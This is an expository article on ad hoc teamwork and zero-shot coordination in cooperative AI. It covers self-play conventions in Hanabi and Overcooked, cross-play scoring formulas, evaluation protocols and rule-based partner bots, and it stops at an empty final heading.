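# Ad hoc teamwork and human-proxy tests of cooperative AI: how they are run and what they measure

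## The problem of cooperating with an unknown partner

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing an artificial agent that can cooperate with partners it has never met or trained with, and with no prior agreement about who does what. An agent is a program, or a robot running one, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that determines each action from what it has observed so far. The problem comes up when robots from different manufacturers share a warehouse, when new software has to work with old software that nobody can change, and when a machine works with a person. Most research on it uses games because their scores drop visibly when partners misunderstand each other.

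### Ad hoc teamwork and its assumptions

*Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (Bowling and McCracken, 2005) is an early statement of the problem. Methods for coordinating robots at the time assumed that one group had developed the whole team together. Bowling and McCracken placed a single agent in an existing robot-soccer team whose members had their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. According to *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Robot Soccer*, the newcomer had a different playbook from its teammates, so it rated each play over many games and predicted which roles they would take.

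The current name and the usual definition come from Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They challenged other researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. (They do not cite the 2005 paper, though *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark paper on language models, credits it with introducing the field.) In their opening example, a cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers without a common language run to help. They need to call an ambulance, check the cyclist's breathing and look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or who knows first aid. The right action for each person depends on who the others are, which they have to work out on the spot. For example, a bystander with first-aid training should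 probably examine the cyclist, but should find something else to do if another bystander turns out to be a doctor.

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, spell out three assumptions behind the definition:

- The team cannot assign roles or train together before the task begins. The agent may still hold general expectations about the kind of partner it will meet.
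- The designer controls one member of the team only. The teammates may learn and adapt, but they do so by their own methods.
- Everyone shares a common goal. A teammate may have private aims as well, such as a striker's bonus for goals, so long as these do not conflict with the common one.

Restricting the design to one team member changes how that member should act. Stone and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, a teacher and a learner, that take turns pulling the arms of a three-armed slot machine. The teacher knows what each arm pays on average and can pull any of them. The learner can reach only the two worse arms, and it pulls whichever has paid best so far. A teacher on its own would pull the best arm every time. In the team, it sometimes does better by pulling one of the learner's arms, because the learner sees the result and chooses better afterwards. The definition of ad hoc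 teamwork rules out reprogramming the learner, which may be an old system or somebody else's.

In practice, "no prior coordination" is a matter of degree. MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues describe a Drop-in Player Challenge at the 2013 RoboCup, the international robot-soccer competition, in which organisers formed teams of players chosen at random from different entrants. The players did not know their teammates or opponents before the game, but they did have a standard communication protocol.

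### Self-play and arbitrary conventions

The common way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which the agent plays against or alongside copies of itself and a learning algorithm shifts its policy towards whatever raised the score. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker that did not need to practise against people.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small examples to show how cooperative games differ from competitive ones. In the competitive example, an agent assumes a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent assumes a perfect partner and aims for an outcome worth 8 points to both, but the partner goes the other way and both get 1, the worst possible result. The agent gains when an opponent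 makes a mistake but loses when a partner does, and it loses more if it didn't allow for the mistake.

Cooperation can fail even when neither partner makes a mistake. All optimal policies are interchangeable in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but in a cooperative game two policies can each be optimal with their own partner and useless with each other. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of two robots that meet head-on and must swerve. Self-play teaches a pair of robots to swerve to the same side, left in some training runs and right in others. Two robots from different, randomly chosen runs crash half the time.

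Swerving left is a convention in the sense defined by the philosopher David Lewis, a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several workable answers. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses this definition. In games with signals, a convention gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. My partner points to one of my cards and tells me that it is green. This is grounded information, because the rules guarantee that the card is green whoever my partner is and whatever they had in mind. If we have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card can be played, "green" also means "play this card". That second meaning comes from our agreement and not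 from the rules, so playing the card may be a blunder with a partner who never made the agreement.

Self-play agents develop such agreements without anyone designing them. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found one agent that named a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card in its hand. An agent from another run of the same method took the same hint to mean that it should play the second card. Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 when paired with agents from other runs.

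Symmetry is part of the cause. Swapping any two colours throughout a Hanabi deck leaves the game unchanged, so the rules do not favour any colour as the signal for "discard", and which one agents use depends on chance in the training run. But symmetry is not the only cause. Hu and colleagues trained agents in a way that prevented them from giving different colours different meanings, and one agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that an outsider would have to be told.

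An agent could instead avoid conventions altogether, and *Off-Belief Learning* trained one to do roughly that. The agent interprets every past action as if a random player had taken it, so that only grounded information is left. It scored 20.92 with a copy of itself, about three points below the self-play agents. That gap is a fair measure of how much conventions help a pair of programs that share them. Pairs that rely on conventions they do not share can do far worse, as the collapse to 2.52 shows.

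People rely on conventions too, but they often work them out by asking why a partner acted as they did. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) observe in *The Hanabi Challenge* that even in their first game, beginners point out playable cards and play cards that a hint has only partly identified, reasoning that the partner must have had a purpose. Experienced players go further, and the community on the website hanab.live publishes and teaches a whole system of conventions. An agent that plays with a person may therefore be able to guess only some of that person's conventions.

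### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination is a related problem that arose from self-play's failures, and writers do not always distinguish it from ad hoc teamwork. Hu and colleagues, who named it in 2020, asked which learning algorithm several designers should agree to use if they will build agents independently, for games they do not yet know, and cannot compare results. They gave the practical example of self-driving cars from different firms meeting in traffic. In zero-shot coordination, each designer runs the agreed algorithm separately, and the finished agents must cooperate the first time they meet.

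Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score of a team in which one member follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂.

- Self-play chooses π₁ and π₂ together so as to make J(π₁, π₂) as large as possible.
- In ad hoc teamwork π₂ comes from a pool of partners outside the designer's control. The designer chooses π₁ alone, to maximise the average of J(π₁, π₂) over that pool. The policy that does this is the best response to the pool.
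- In zero-shot coordination the designers choose an algorithm, and they want a high J when π₁ comes from one run of it and π₂ from another.

Ad hoc teamwork and coordination between designers who can agree on an algorithm can have opposite solutions in the same game. In an example from Hu and colleagues, two players each choose one of ten levers without consulting. If they choose the same lever, they both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give 1 point and one gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, a different one in each run. An agent that will meet partners from such runs should also choose one of the nine. It will match its partner one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points, while the 0.9 lever would give it nothing because no partner ever chooses it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that choosing among the nine is the ad hoc solution. Designers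 who can agree on an algorithm should agree on one that picks the 0.9 lever, the only lever both players can single out without labels, so the players score 0.9 every time.

Hu and colleagues' other-play algorithm finds the odd lever by training each agent with a copy of itself whose labels are randomly shuffled. It maximises the average score J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. After shuffling, agents that choose one of the nine equal levers match only by chance, while agents that choose the odd lever still match every time.

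Treutlein and colleagues objected to the whole set-up. Other-play can end in a tie between several equally good but incompatible policies. Designers who share an algorithm can fix this by adding a tie-breaking rule, and Treutlein and colleagues proved that the resulting algorithm is optimal for the problem as they had formalised it. But an arbitrary tie-breaking rule agreed in advance is the kind of convention that zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. They suggested that designers should be allowed to share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. I think the objection is strong, and it shows that designers who use "the same algorithm" may also be sharing conventions.

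Researchers differ on how to separate zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues add that ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its partner during play, whereas pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to change a policy. Under either definition, a good result in zero-shot coordination is evidence about partners from the same algorithm, not about people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats play with people as a specialised form of ad hoc teamwork in which the pool of partners consists of human strategies.

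### Hanabi: interpreting signals

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar partners comes from two games that are difficult for different reasons. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, with a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four in larger games, and only the other players can see them.

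A player does one of three things on each turn:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token and draws a replacement.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card for its stack, it goes on the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

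Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, the team loses its third life, or the deck has run out and everyone has had one more turn. The team scores a point for every card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Under the published rules, the score is zero if the team loses all its lives, although many researchers count the cards played up to that point.

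Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, four from completed stacks and 17 from discards. This is too few to tell players the colour and rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so a high score requires getting more from each hint than its literal content.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives an example from the card game Hanabi of how little grounded information, meaning what follows from the hints and visible cards alone, can tell a player. Hints have told the player that a card is red or blue and that its rank is between 2 and 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. After the player rules out every copy visible on the table, in the discard pile and in the partner's hand, the card could be any of eight, three of which are playable. Going by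 grounded information, the player has a 37.5% chance of success and would do better to wait, but if the partner hints only at playable cards, the player should play it at once.

Skilled players build further inferences on that one. In a move called the finesse, Anna tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. Carl assumes it is the white 2, which the team can use, but it is the red 2, and the red 1 has not been played yet. Ben, who plays between them, can see Carl's card and wonders why Anna would lead Carl into a mistake. The only good explanation is that Ben himself holds the red 1, in a predictable position such as his most recently drawn card. He plays that card without seeing it, which makes Carl's 2 playable, and the team gets two cards played for one token. Every step depends on what a player believes about another player's reasons. If Ben is a program that has never encountered the move,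 it won't play the red 1, and the team will lose a life when Carl plays his 2.

### Overcooked: sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues wrote a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks in an awkwardly built kitchen, for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the cooks make as many as they can before time runs out, which is after 400 steps in the main experiments. At every step a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it.

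In Overcooked-AI, the cooks have to keep out of each other's way and divide up the work, with no hints to interpret. Each of the five original kitchens tests this differently. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, both cooks have to travel around a loop between opposite corners. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter works better than carrying them around, but this plan is easy to miss. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job.

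Carroll and colleagues describe a failure in that last kitchen. A person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the team would do best if the person fetched the onion and the agent delivered the soup. The person reaches for a dish instead. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will turn back for the onion, so it keeps heading for its own supply of dishes. Both cooks end up going for a dish, and the pot still needs an onion.

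A low score in Overcooked can be hard to interpret. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism that standard tests can confuse coordination with coverage, the range of situations an agent met in training. A new partner may lead an agent into arrangements of cooks, pots and onions that never occurred in its training, and the agent may then fail only because the situation is unfamiliar, as it might with any partner. A newer version of the game, OvercookedV2, hides some information from the cooks and adds chance events, so they need to adapt to each other more during play.

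### Why programs stand in for people

The natural way to test whether an agent works well with people is to pair it with them. Researchers do this, but they more often use a human proxy, a program that takes the person's place as test partner. Some proxies follow hand-written rules, and others imitate human play from recorded games.

The first reason is that human games cost money to collect. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, includes a set of human games of Level-Based Foraging, in which players on a grid collect food together. To collect these games, the researchers needed approval from a university ethics board and paid 180 participants 8 to 9 US dollars an hour. Each participant played two practice games and eight that counted, for a total of 1,440 games excluding practice. The researchers then removed participants who did not seem to be playing in good faith, for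 example because they stood idle for more than 15% of their actions, which left 1,299 games.

That is a respectable collection for the field, but a learning algorithm would use it up almost at once. In the library's own benchmark, training one agent on this game takes 30 million steps, or at least 600,000 games at the human study's limit of 50 steps per game. Testing takes fewer games than training, but programs still play far more of them than people do. When Hu and colleagues compared self-play with other-play in 2020, they had each pair of programs play 10,000 games of Hanabi. In their test with people, 20 members of a board-game club each played once with each of two agents. Some Hanabi deals cannot be won, so luck matters a great deal over 40 games, and the researchers had to give the same deck to two different people to make the comparison fair.

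People are also hard to hold constant. They learn during a session, so Hu and colleagues varied which agent each person played with first. Some also play far more than others. In one public collection of 2,040 Hanabi games between people and programs, Fukushima and colleagues found that two of the 228 participants had supplied 53% of the human plays, while the median participant had played two games. Researchers who repeat such a study will get different people with different habits, so they cannot easily tell whether a change in score is due to the agent or the participants.

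Using a program in place of a human partner avoids most of these problems. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their proxies on a server and give every entrant 1,000 games with them, so an agent submitted next year will face the same partners as one submitted today. The proxies respond to their partner within a game because their input includes everything that has happened so far. But their parameters are fixed, so unlike a person, they don't learn from one game to the next.

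## How a test is set up and scored

Besides choosing the partners, a researcher has to decide which seat the agent takes, what it may know about its partners beforehand, and how to combine many scores into one number. Any of these decisions can change which of two agents ranks higher.

### One evaluation, step by step

Stone and colleagues proposed a procedure for deciding which of two agents, a₀ and a₁, is the better ad hoc teammate. It requires a domain D (a family of tasks), a pool A of possible teammates, and a score s(B, d) for a team B on a task d. In robot soccer, each task could be a match against a particular opponent, and the score could be the number of goals. A team's score on the same task may vary between attempts, so some steps use the expected score, E[s(B, d)].

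Every agent in the pool must be competent, meaning that it belongs to at least one team from the pool whose expected score reaches a minimum, s_min. An agent can meet this standard even if it can do nothing alone. For example, when the task is to push boxes too heavy for one robot, a robot is competent if some team that includes it can push them.

The comparison then runs as follows:

1. Draw a task d at random from D.
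2. Draw a team B of at least two agents at random from A, accepting only teams whose expected score on d is at least s_min.
3. Remove one member of B at random.
4. Put a₀ in the empty place, let the team perform the task, and add the team's score to a₀'s total.
5. Put a₁ in the same place, with the same teammates and the same task, and add that score to a₁'s total.
6. Go back to step 1.

The agent with the larger total is the better ad hoc teammate for that domain and that pool. The minimum in step 2 excludes teams that would fail whoever joined them, since their games provide little evidence about the newcomer. Step 3 removes a player at random so that the newcomer can't prepare for a single role. The goalkeeper may be missing in one match and an attacker in the next, and a good newcomer should notice the gap and fill it. Steps 4 and 5 use the same teammates so that neither agent wins by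 happening to draw stronger partners.

The two agents know D and A in advance, but not which team they will join. How much this helps them depends on the pool A. If the pool is five known programs, an agent could prepare a response to each and then only have to recognise which one it had met. If the pool is infinite, the agent may know only a limit on what teammates can do, such as a top speed of two metres per second. Stone and colleagues expected researchers to begin with narrow pools and tasks and widen them later.

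The procedure does not specify how many repetitions are enough or how large a difference in totals should count. The totals also reflect individual skill, not just teamwork. A fast robot that ignores its teammates may outscore a slow one that cooperates well, so the comparison is most informative when the two agents are about equally good on their own.

### What the agent may see beforehand

Bard and colleagues proposed a more specific protocol for Hanabi. The partners come from a held-out pool of agents that the agent under test did not play with in training. Before each game, the agent under test receives the records of ten games that its partner played with copies of itself. It plays one game with that partner, in a randomly chosen seat, and the researcher then erases its memory. The researcher repeats this at least 1,000 times for each partner, using at least 100 different sets of ten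 records.

The agent can study its partner's conventions in the records, and might notice, for example, that the partner's copies usually discard their first card after a hint of "red". This still counts as ad hoc teamwork because the agent cannot practise with the partner or agree on anything with it. Bard and colleagues also considered giving the agent ten practice games, or giving it no information and averaging its scores over the first ten games. They preferred the records because these focus the test on recognising what a partner intends. Erasing the memory means that the agent starts each of the 1,000 games with no experience of playing with its partner.

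If the agent's partners in a game with three to five players are also strangers to each other, a misunderstanding between them may cause the team to fail. The protocol therefore fills all the other seats with copies of one partner, so that the agent under test is the only newcomer.

Bard and colleagues also asked for two sets of figures to help interpret the result. The first is each partner's score with copies of itself. An average of 12 with a partner is good if that partner scores 13 with its copies, but poor if it scores 23. The second is a table of the held-out partners' scores with one another, to check that they are diverse. If they all play well together, they probably share conventions, and testing with ten of them adds little to testing with one.

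Bard and colleagues designed their protocol to test whether an agent can learn a partner's conventions from records of ten sample games, but the agents in their own experiments did not use the records. Eleven trained agents played in every pairing. In the two-player game, each scored 20 or more with itself, but some scored almost nothing with any other agent. These results measure only whether the agents' fixed conventions happen to be compatible.

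### Self-play, cross-play and held-out partners

Most published scores come from a simpler test. The researcher trains several agents with the same program, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Each agent then plays with every other agent, and the researcher records each pair's average score in a square grid.

As before, J(πᵢ, πⱼ) is a team's average score, now with agent i in the first seat and agent j in the second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas for S agents:

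- **Self-play score:** SP = (1/S) Σᵢ J(πᵢ, πᵢ), the average of the grid's diagonal.
- **Cross-play score of one pair:** XP(i, j) = ½ [J(πᵢ, πⱼ) + J(πⱼ, πᵢ)], the average over the two ways of seating them.
- **Cross-play score of the algorithm:** XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) Σ J(πᵢ, πⱼ) over all i ≠ j, the average of everything off the diagonal.

The difference between the self-play and cross-play scores (SP − XP) measures how much the agents' score drops when they play with partners they did not train with. A small difference does not by itself show that agents cooperate well, because agents that play equally badly with everyone also have one.

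For a test with held-out partners in a game of n players, Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, place the agent under test, π_A, in each seat in turn and fill the remaining seats with one partner's policy:

J_AHT(π_A, πⱼ) = (1/n) [J(π_A, πⱼ, …, πⱼ) + … + J(πⱼ, …, πⱼ, π_A)]

The final score is the average of J_AHT(π_A, πⱼ) over all partners πⱼ in the held-out set. A best response maximises the same average, but over the partners used in training.

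In larger teams, "cross-play" can also mean a harder test in which every player comes from a different training run. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) use this version in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* and average the scores over the seating orders. One set of their five-player Hanabi agents averaged 24.09 in self-play and 0.32 in cross-play. The cross-play score is for five agents that had not trained with one another, so it is not comparable with the score of one newcomer among four copies of the same partner.

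Scores also depend on how agents are divided between training and testing. Hammond and colleagues took 13 Hanabi agents trained by self-play, used some of them as training partners for a best response, and tested it with the rest. The best response averaged 8.15 with one training partner, 13.09 with six and 14.69 with eleven. The last figure is less certain than the middle one, with a standard error of 1.05 against 0.49, probably because only two agents were left to test with in each division. (A standard error estimates how far an average would typically move if the researcher repeated the experiment with a fresh sample.) Hammond and colleagues effectively increased the number of test partners by shuffling the colour labels, which makes one partner that relies on colour conventions behave like several.

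### A worked example: cat or dog

A small game from Hu and colleagues' paper on off-belief learning shows how self-play and cross-play can rank the same two strategies in opposite orders. Alice sees an animal, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without changing the score, or she can remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the team 5 points. She can also end the game, which earns the team 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns it half a point.

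The best plan for a pair that trains together is to use the light. Nothing in the game links the light to either animal, so "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others. Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play agents and paired each run's Alice with each run's Bob. About half the pairings scored +10 and the rest −10.

Suppose that exactly five of the ten agents use "on" for cat and five use it for dog. Each agent scores +10 with itself, so the self-play score is +10. Of the nine other agents, four share its code and five use the opposite one. Its average with them is

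(4 × 10 − 5 × 10) / 9 = −10/9 ≈ −1.1

All ten agents get the same result, so the cross-play score is also −1.1. A researcher who mistakenly left the diagonal in the average would get exactly 0.

If Alice removes the barrier, she gives up 5 points, but Bob can then see the animal and wins 10, so the pair scores +5. Any two agents that follow this plan get the same result, whether or not they trained together. Using the light scores higher in self-play, 10 to 5, but lower in cross-play, −1.1 to 5. The off-belief learning agents chose to remove the barrier.

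They scored +5 with partners of the same kind. A Bob trained in self-play may never have seen the barrier removed, and his training doesn't guarantee that he would then name the animal in front of him.

### Partners from other algorithms

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, objected that ordinary cross-play is too narrow because all the agents come from one algorithm. They called it intra-algorithm cross-play and defined an inter-algorithm version, in which an agent plays with agents from every other algorithm in the experiment. The score depends on which algorithms the researcher included, so scores from different experiments are not comparable. The choice of algorithms can also bias the result unintentionally. If most of them are designed for coordination with strangers, their agents will tend to be paired with partners they work well with.

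Lucas and Allen's remedy was one-sided cross-play. The agent under test comes from an algorithm α designed for coordination, and its partners come only from a set 𝓑 of algorithms that were not:

XP₁(α) = average of J(πᵢ, πⱼ), with πᵢ from α and πⱼ from an algorithm in 𝓑

In their experiments, 𝓑 contained three self-play methods. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 40 partners from four such methods and reported both kinds of cross-play for two-player Hanabi. Its method, ScaPT, trains an agent with a varied population of partners.

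| Training method | Cross-play within the algorithm | One-sided cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-belief learning has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second, behind even plain self-play. This shows that agents can have near-perfect cross-play scores and still fail almost completely with partners from outside their algorithm. Hui and colleagues conclude that off-belief learning lacks genuine zero-shot coordination ability, which goes too far because zero-shot coordination concerns only agents trained with the same algorithm, and off-belief learning succeeds with those.

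One-sided cross-play has its own bias. Self-play partners tend to use private codes that no outsider would guess, so a high score shows only that an agent can cope with partners who use such codes. People differ from these partners, and an agent could cope well with one group and badly with the other. Hui and colleagues warn that the 40 partners cannot represent every possible stranger, and they report both measures for that reason.

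### Choices that move the score

**Strict or partial scoring.** A Hanabi team that loses all its lives gets zero under strict scoring but keeps its points under partial scoring. If a pair finishes half its games with 20 points and loses its last life with 14 points in the other half, it averages 17 under partial scoring and 10 under strict scoring. Bard and colleagues suggest that the choice makes little difference in self-play, where partners do not misread each other, but they found that it mattered considerably with unfamiliar partners. They use strict scoring, as do Hu and colleagues. A 2018 Hanabi competition used partial scoring, so an average from it can look respectable even if teams lost all their lives in many of the games.

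Alice and Bob have different jobs, so an agent may be easy to work with in one role and difficult in the other. In a version of the cat-or-dog game where removing the barrier costs 3 points, Forkel and colleagues found agents that removed the barrier as Alice but, as Bob, still took the light to stand for a particular animal. Suppose, with the original payoffs, that such an agent meets a partner who uses the opposite code for the light. When the agent plays Alice, the pair scores +5 if the partner names the animal it sees. When they swap roles, the agent misreads the light and the pair scores −10. The average over both roles is −2.5, but testing the agent only as Alice would give +5.

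**Which agents count.** In the other-play paper, Hu and colleagues gave a second cross-play score for each method, which left out the worst agent in the grid. Comparing the two scores shows whether a single failed training run caused a low average. The second score is more lenient, since a designer whose agent will play with strangers cannot remove the worst of them. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting both scores.

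**Training settings.** Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with a standard self-play algorithm that includes a small reward for keeping choices random, and varied only the size of that reward. At a setting of 0.01, the two-player agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. At 0.05, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45. With three players, the cross-play average rose from 3.57 to 24.28. Self-play scores barely reflected the difference, so a researcher who tuned the agents on self-play alone could easily have chosen the worse setting and blamed the algorithm for the poor cross-play results.

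Rewarding randomness works less well in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, where the gap closed only when the reward was so large that the agents could barely learn to play. Scores also depend on how agents choose their actions during the test. In Hanabi and Overcooked, agents trained with a large reward for randomness scored much better if they always took their most probable action when tested.

**Number of training runs.** A cross-play score depends partly on chance, both in the deal in each game and in which conventions the training runs happened to produce. Playing more games with each pair reduces the effect of the deal. "Off-Belief Learning", by Hu and colleagues, used 5,000 games to evaluate each model. Only more training runs can reduce the effect of which conventions emerged. With two self-play agents in the cat-or-dog game, the cross-play score is either +10 or −10, however many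 games they play. With ten agents, a five-five split between two conventions gives −1.1 and a seven-three split gives +0.7.

Wolski and colleagues observed a similar pattern in Yokai, where cross-play scores clustered around several values. A study with too few runs can miss a cluster. But runs can take a long time, and published grids are often small. Forkel and colleagues' main Hanabi results come from four or five runs per method, and a single two-player run took more than 40 hours.

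**Standard errors.** A grid of ten agents has 90 entries off the diagonal, but these are not independent because each agent appears in 18 of them. One bad training run can therefore affect 18 entries, and a formula that assumes independence usually gives a standard error that is too small. Forkel and colleagues proposed an alternative, which Wolski and colleagues adopted, in which each agent is used in only one pairing within an implementation.

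Wolski and colleagues also argue that the usual grid gives weak agents a disproportionate share of the pairings. In one of their implementations, three of the eight agents were noticeably worse than the rest, and those three would take part in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal pairings, or about 64%. But pairing the eight agents off at random gives the same expected share, so the average over the whole grid is not biased. Random pairing does correct the estimate of how uncertain that average is.

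Forkel and colleagues did not use their own correction for the main Hanabi results, keeping the older formulas to match earlier work and save computing time. So their best-known comparison, 24.45 against a previous record of 24.30, is less secure than its standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 suggest. The rise from 15.45 to 24.45 is far too large for the missing correction to matter.

### One program or many

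Zero-shot coordination is meant for designers who each write their own program, but researchers nearly always test it by running one program from different seeds, because having several teams implement the same algorithm from scratch would take too much work. These tests don't vary the many details that an algorithm's description leaves open, which can differ between programs and might produce different conventions.

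Wolski and colleagues tested this with other-play in Yokai. They made 22 implementations by changing, for example, the type of neural network, the number of layers, the starting weights and the schedule for reducing the learning rate. They trained each one eight times, which gave 176 policies. They discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5 and paired the agents from the other 11.

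Agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 with each other (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation therefore lowered the score by almost nothing beyond the drop from changing the seed.

Discarding half the implementations is reasonable, since a designer can measure self-play without unfamiliar partners and would not release an agent that failed it, but it limits the finding to programs that pass that check. The same group also wrote all 22 versions by altering known details, whereas separate teams might interpret the algorithm itself differently. The experiment covers only one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm, because a single training run took up to nine hours.

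Published Hanabi scores for the same method can differ widely. Other-play's cross-play score in the two-player game is 21.77 in Hu and colleagues' off-belief learning paper and 14.94 in Hui and colleagues' experiments. Each group averaged scores among its own agents, and the two groups may have used different networks or additional training tasks, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The gap is larger than many of the differences between methods that researchers use cross-play to measure.

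## Hand-written bots and generated pools of partners

When researchers test an agent with held-out partners, the easiest partners to understand are scripted bots, which follow hand-written rules. Rank bots and colour bots, which also appear in Hanabi research, instead learn to play through training. Writing scripted bots is slow, and a handful of them covers few ways of playing, so researchers also generate pools of partners.

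### A Hanabi bot, rule by rule

Many Hanabi experiments use bots from Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*. Each bot is an ordered list of rules. On its turn, the bot goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies. One of them, IGGI, has five rules:

1. Play a card if its colour and rank are both known and it is playable.
2. Play a card that is certain to be playable, even if its exact identity is unknown.
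3. Tell a partner about a useful card in their hand, naming its colour or rank, whichever they do not know yet.
4. Discard a card if enough is known about it to rule out playing it.
5. Discard the card that has been in the hand longest.

Suppose two players have built the red stack up to 2 and the other four stacks up to 1, and nobody has discarded a 2. IGGI's partner holds one 2, which is yellow, and knows its rank but not its colour. IGGI has received one hint that its second-oldest card is a 1 and another that its third-oldest is a 2.

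Rule 1 does not apply, because IGGI does not know both the colour and the rank of any card. Rule 2 does not apply either. IGGI's 2 is playable if it is yellow, green, blue or white, but it could be the second red 2, and playing that would lose a life. Rule 3 applies, so IGGI uses a token to tell its partner that the partner's 2 is yellow. If the team had no tokens, IGGI would discard its 1 under rule 4, because 1s are useless now that every stack has started. If it also had no useless card, it would discard its oldest card under rule 5.

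A person who told IGGI about its 2 would probably have meant "play this", but IGGI uses only grounded information and doesn't consider why its partner gave a hint. Even on grounded information alone, the 2 is probably playable, since seven of the eight 2s that IGGI cannot see are playable. Piers, a longer version of IGGI, has an extra rule that comes before the hint rule. If the team has more than one life left, Piers plays any card with at least a 60% chance of being playable. With the same hand, it would play the 2.

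IGGI's published rules do not cover every position. Players may not discard when the team has all eight hint tokens, so if IGGI then has no safe card to play and no useful card to hint at, none of its rules applies. Piers also has a rule for giving a random hint, which covers this case.

### Bots that expect their own code

IGGI relies only on grounded information, so it can play safely with a partner that follows different rules. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), it averaged 15.87 points with a copy of itself and 16.85 with Piers. Other scripted bots score higher with copies of themselves but depend on the partner running the same program.

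SmartBot, one of the bots that Bard and colleagues tested, keeps track of what each player can know about their cards and draws conclusions from what its partners do. It can sometimes work out that a card is safe before anyone spends a hint on it. It averaged 22.99 in two-player games with itself. But its reasoning assumes that its partners are also SmartBots. When they are not, it can reach false conclusions, and may even decide that one of its own cards cannot be any card in the deck. (People who played with both SmartBot and an other-play agent still preferred SmartBot.)

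HatBot uses a code from a family of logic puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. In a five-player game everyone holds four cards, so HatBot can recommend one of eight actions to each partner. The numbers 0 to 3 stand for playing the first to fourth card, and 4 to 7 for discarding the first to fourth. HatBot also has eight kinds of hint, because it can name a colour or a rank to any of its four partners. If its recommendations to them are 3, 0, 6 and 4, the total is 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives hint number 5.

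The third partner sees everyone's cards except its own, so it can work out that the other three recommendations were 3, 0 and 4, which total 7. Its own recommendation must be 6 for the remainder to be 5, so it discards its third card. One hint has given instructions to four players, but a partner who doesn't know the code would learn only the colour or rank that HatBot named.

### Ready-made collections

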